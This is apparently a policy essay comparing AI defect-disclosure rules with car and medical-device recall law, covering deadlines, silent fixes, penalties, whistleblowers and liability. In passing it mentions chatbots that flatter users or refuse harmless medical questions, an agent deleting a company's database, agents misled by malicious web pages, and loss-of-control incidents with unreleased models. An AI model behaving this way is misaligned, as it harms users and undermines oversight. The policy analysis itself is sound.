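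A stricter rule would start the deadline from an event whose time is recorded, such as a failed internal test or a report from an outside researcher. The developer would have a short period to assess it, as American consumer law allows, and would have to record its decision either way. The Kill Switch Act's record-keeping duty would support this, because a deadline is hard to enforce if the logs no longer exist.

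The best evidence on how well a fixed deadline would work is Project Zero, where vendors met most of the deadlines that began with an outsider's report. But they also knew that the team would publish the flaws. Device makers file most injury reports within their 30-day limit, though nobody knows how quickly they would file without it. There is good evidence that firms shouldn't choose the deadline themselves, but only indirect evidence that a fixed deadline speeds up corrections.

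A strict reporting deadline could also discourage a developer from running the tests that would trigger it. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this for firms that aren't strictly liable. New York's wording leaves room for this behavior, because it covers facts the developer learned but doesn't mention facts a careful developer would have found. The consumer product rule covers both.

A deadline also could not start with every complaint. Software maintainers already struggle to check AI-generated vulnerability reports, and a chatbot with millions of users attracts far vaguer complaints. The deadline could instead start with a cluster of similar complaints or any report of serious harm.

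### Reporting fixes that have already shipped

American car law treats a remote safety fix as a recall even if every car already has the new software. AI developers have no comparable general duty. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a public report when a developer deploys a "new or substantially modified" model, but a change to a filter or system prompt may leave the model unchanged.

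European rules have a similar gap. The European Commission's guidance offers a computing-power threshold for deciding when a modification is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly fits further training and misses many of the changes developers make around a deployed model.

The case for a duty to report is that companies are more tempted to fix a defect silently when the fix is cheap, though nobody has counted how often this happens. The harm silent fixes can do is better documented, at least in the case of GM, which changed a defective ignition switch without changing its part number.

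With AI models, another reason to report a completed fix is that old copies may still be running. If a developer corrects its chatbot without telling anyone, customers who use an older snapshot or a cloud company's copy still have the fault and know of no reason to switch. Reporting the fix would also help other developers whose models have the same fault, and let a regulator check that the fix works.

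The rule would work best in two parts. Developers would log every change to a listed component, such as the system prompt or a filter, whether or not they thought it concerned safety. They would then separately report any change that reduces an unreasonable risk of harm. A developer could still describe a safety fix as an ordinary improvement, but the regulator could compare its explanation with the log. The rule would create a lot of paperwork, which would help only if someone read it.

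Developers could briefly delay the public version of a report if publishing it would help people misuse models that haven't been corrected yet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows vendors such a delay. Developers shouldn't delay the report to the regulator.

### Lower liability for early reporters

Galasso and Luo found that public injury reports about medical devices predicted mass lawsuits, while hidden reports didn't. This is good evidence that disclosure attracts claims. It doesn't show that reducing those claims would make manufacturers disclose defects earlier, and no study has tested that directly.

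Lawmakers control only part of the cost of disclosure, so a discount is less powerful than it looks in the sum above. There, halving the cost removes the need for a penalty at a 50 percent chance of discovery. But if lawsuits make up $10 million of the $20 million and lost customers make up the rest, the law would have to cancel every lawsuit to halve the cost, and injured people would lose the compensation they could have won.

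Barring the use of a fix as proof of fault harms victims less. US federal courts already do this under Rule 407, though it didn't prevent the surge of claims over Baycol. For AI, such a rule would probably help most by easing developers' fear that correcting a model will look like an admission of fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, takes the opposite approach. Under it, courts consider recalls and other safety interventions, including the manufacturer's own, when deciding whether a product was defective. The directive also makes manufacturers liable for harm from missing safety updates while the product is under their control. A developer therefore has more reason to correct a model and perhaps less reason to announce the correction. However, the directive makes silent fixes less appealing by letting courts order a firm to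 hand over evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

American proposals to shield AI developers from liability have not aimed at early reporting of defects. The RISE Act of 2025 would have paired a conditional shield with a duty to disclose information about model training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). A developer could meet that duty at release and still hide a defect it found six months later.

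A narrower discount seems easier to defend. A developer that reports within the deadline could escape regulatory penalties and punitive damages, which exist to punish, but would still owe compensation. This would reduce the cost of disclosure by less than a broader discount would, so getting developers to report would depend more on the chance that a concealed defect is discovered.

### Penalties that grow with delay

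A flat penalty gives a firm no further reason to hurry once it has missed the deadline. The capped civil fine for American vehicles has this weakness. The July FRONTIER Act would instead fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. If a missing report counted as one continuing violation, the maximum fine for the firm in the example would reach the required $180 million only if the violation was discovered 180 days after the deadline. If it was discovered after 30 days, the maximum would be $30 million, and a silent fix would still have been cheaper.

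Daily fines could also discourage firms that are already late from reporting. Suppose a developer facing fines of $1 million a day is 200 days late and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone will expose it after another 200 days. Reporting now would cost $220 million, made up of $20 million in disclosure costs and $200 million in fines. Staying silent has an expected cost of $42 million, which is 10 percent of the $20 million in disclosure costs plus $400 million in fines. The developer will report only if the regulator reduces the $200 million fine to less than $22 million.

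So a daily penalty needs a large reduction for firms that report a fault before anyone else finds it, whereas GM earned its credit by cooperating afterwards.

All of this is theory, and no natural experiment compares a flat fine with a rising one.

### A confidential first stage

In the model by Cho and colleagues, announcing an investigation immediately leads firms to hide some defects that they would report in confidence. The model favours public announcements only when the expected harm and the recall cost are both high and the defect probably exists. A hosted AI model is usually cheap to correct, so this reasoning favours a private first report. But Cho and colleagues don't model silent fixes, so their result is a reason to try confidentiality and only weak evidence that confidentiality works.

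California has already gone a long way in this direction. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records act and gives large developers a confidential channel for summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first reports may show how many incidents developers disclose, but no earlier figure exists for comparison.

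The usual objection to keeping an investigation confidential is that people go on using a product that the regulator already suspects is defective. This objection is weaker for hosted models, because a developer can put a temporary filter in place while the investigation continues, and the regulator could make confidentiality conditional on that. Developers can't remotely protect people who use downloadable weights, so those users need to know about a fault sooner.

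Confidentiality should also end after a fixed period, as it does under Project Zero's policy, so that outsiders can judge whether the regulator has acted. The CPSC's slow public warnings suggest that regulators may need deadlines as much as developers do.

### Detection by outsiders

In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent reduces the penalty needed by a factor of nine. The chance of discovery is also the part of the calculation with the most evidence behind it. Vendors patched software flaws faster after disclosure, users noticed most of the well-documented faults in deployed AI models, and a former engineer helped to expose late engine recalls at Hyundai and Kia. None of these cases proves that more outside detection makes firms report faults nobody else has noticed, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone setting the right fine.

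Under California's law, companies design their own safety practices and the government is supposed to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly, but say the state must still make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that there is no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

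Whistleblowers would need stronger protection than they have now. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its threshold is too high to cover warnings about many ordinary defects. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. New York's law lacks California's employee protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

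Paying whistleblowers may matter as well. Car industry whistleblowers receive a share of the penalties only if the penalties exceed $1 million. In California, the penalty for a single violation can't exceed $1 million, so the same scheme would often pay nothing there. A legislature that wanted to copy the car programme would have to raise the fines or fund the awards from another source.

Most of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that could discourage independent testing. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under a clause against competing uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. That was a dispute between rivals, but a university team could reasonably worry about the same clause. Legal protection for good-faith testing would impose little burden and would help reveal changes that a developer hasn't announced. Regulators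 would also have to vary the test questions or keep some secret, because developers could otherwise correct only what the tests measure.

Outsiders are unlikely to find faults that appear only inside the developer. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Only employees and auditors are likely to reveal such faults.

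### Personal exposure of executives

Managers who expect to leave before a defect surfaces don't bear most of the later cost. Making them personally answerable should therefore speed up disclosure, though the main statistical evidence for this is weak. After some US states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers, firms issued fewer recalls and issued them later, but it is doubtful whether those laws reduced lawsuits.

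In 2023 a federal jury convicted two executives of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers that could catch fire, of failing to report the defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Both later received prison sentences of more than three years. They were the first individuals convicted of this offense under the consumer product law, so the case provides little evidence about deterrence.

Personal liability could also backfire. At GM nobody told the top executives about the switch, and executives who could go to prison for what they know have a reason to prefer not being told. To avoid this, a rule would have to name the person who signs each decision not to report and hold that person responsible for how the developer investigated the problem. The July FRONTIER Act is much narrower, since its criminal penalties apply to wilful violations of an emergency order.

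### For and against strong liability

Supporters of liability argue that reporting duties have little force if nobody pays for the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that in one proposed framework, liability for severe harms without a "blanket safe harbor" would put consequences behind the other obligations. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would raise the cost of leaving a fault in place, and the evidence from cars and medical devices suggests that firms respond to such costs. Judging by reported injuries, medical devices became safer when a change in FDA class exposed their makers to more lawsuits.

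Liability works only where victims can tell what hurt them. A developer whose agent deletes a company's database will hear about it within hours, but one whose chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice may not. Ben-Shahar's argument is strongest for the second kind of harm, because victims could learn what hurt them only from a public correction.

American courts haven't settled which kind of claim applies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over her son's death go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. The defendants later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling, and the judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

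The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also proposed draft legislation to make it easier to sue developers.

Opponents say such liability would hold back useful products. Reason argues that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy. The device research gives them some support, since firms facing mass litigation introduced fewer new devices and may have put off safer designs until the litigation ended. An AI developer that delayed a correction for the same reason would leave every user exposed to the fault.

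But most of that decline was confined to the disputed devices. Delaying a fix is also much harder to justify when the fix takes an afternoon. A court could reduce any remaining incentive to delay by refusing to admit the correction as proof of fault.

Ben-Shahar raises the stronger objection, that liability encourages silence if it falls mainly on firms that announce a fault. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by basing liability on the harm rather than the announcement, and by giving courts access to a developer's logs. They should be cautious about relying on liability alone for faults that victims can't recognise.

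### Where the comparison with cars fails

Engineers rarely disagree that a car whose brakes fail is defective, but there is no comparable agreement about whether a chatbot is defective if it flatters people or refuses too many harmless medical questions. Correcting one of these faults can also worsen the other. The state laws avoid this problem by listing extreme incidents, which gives them a clear trigger but leaves out most faults that a recall rule would cover.

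Regulators could instead base reporting rules on developers' own promises. If a developer publishes an expected rate of dangerous advice for a model and later finds a much higher rate, it would have to report the difference. Developers could respond by promising less, so regulators would need minimum standards for the most serious harms.

Downloadable models are a harder case, because the developer can't correct copies that other people run. If those people have changed the model, it is also unclear who is responsible for the defect. Abraham and Bucknall leave these models outside their proposed triggers for that reason. A useful rule might require only prompt notice and a corrected version, but then the decision to publish the weights matters more than any later correction.

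Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the developer runs the model. An agent may act on a user's instructions, through another company's software, after reading a malicious web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of an identifiable liable party among the ways such systems fail. Takata's airbags caused a similar problem for 19 carmakers, but each could at least identify the part.

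The same model also behaves differently for different people. If a model gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, and people held 100 million conversations with it each day, about 100 conversations a day would go wrong. A researcher who ran 10,000 test conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. The developer could search its own conversation records, although privacy promises may limit what it keeps and reads.

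Car defects, like flaws in AI models, cause harm only some of the time, and most weak switches never caused a crash. But an investigator can take a switch apart and measure it. To investigate a harmful conversation, the investigator needs the exact model version, the instructions it had that day and the user's earlier messages. A developer that has since changed the model may be unable to reproduce what the user saw.
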